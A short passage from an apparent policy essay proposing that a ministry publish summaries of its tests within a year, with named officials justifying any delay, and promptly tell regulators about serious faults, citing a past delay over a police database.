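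A deadline for publication would make delays like the one over the police database less likely. The ministry could promise to publish a summary of each test within a year, unless a named official gave a written reason to wait. It should tell the relevant regulator or overseer about a serious fault immediately, because they can press for a correction long before it is safe to tell the public.
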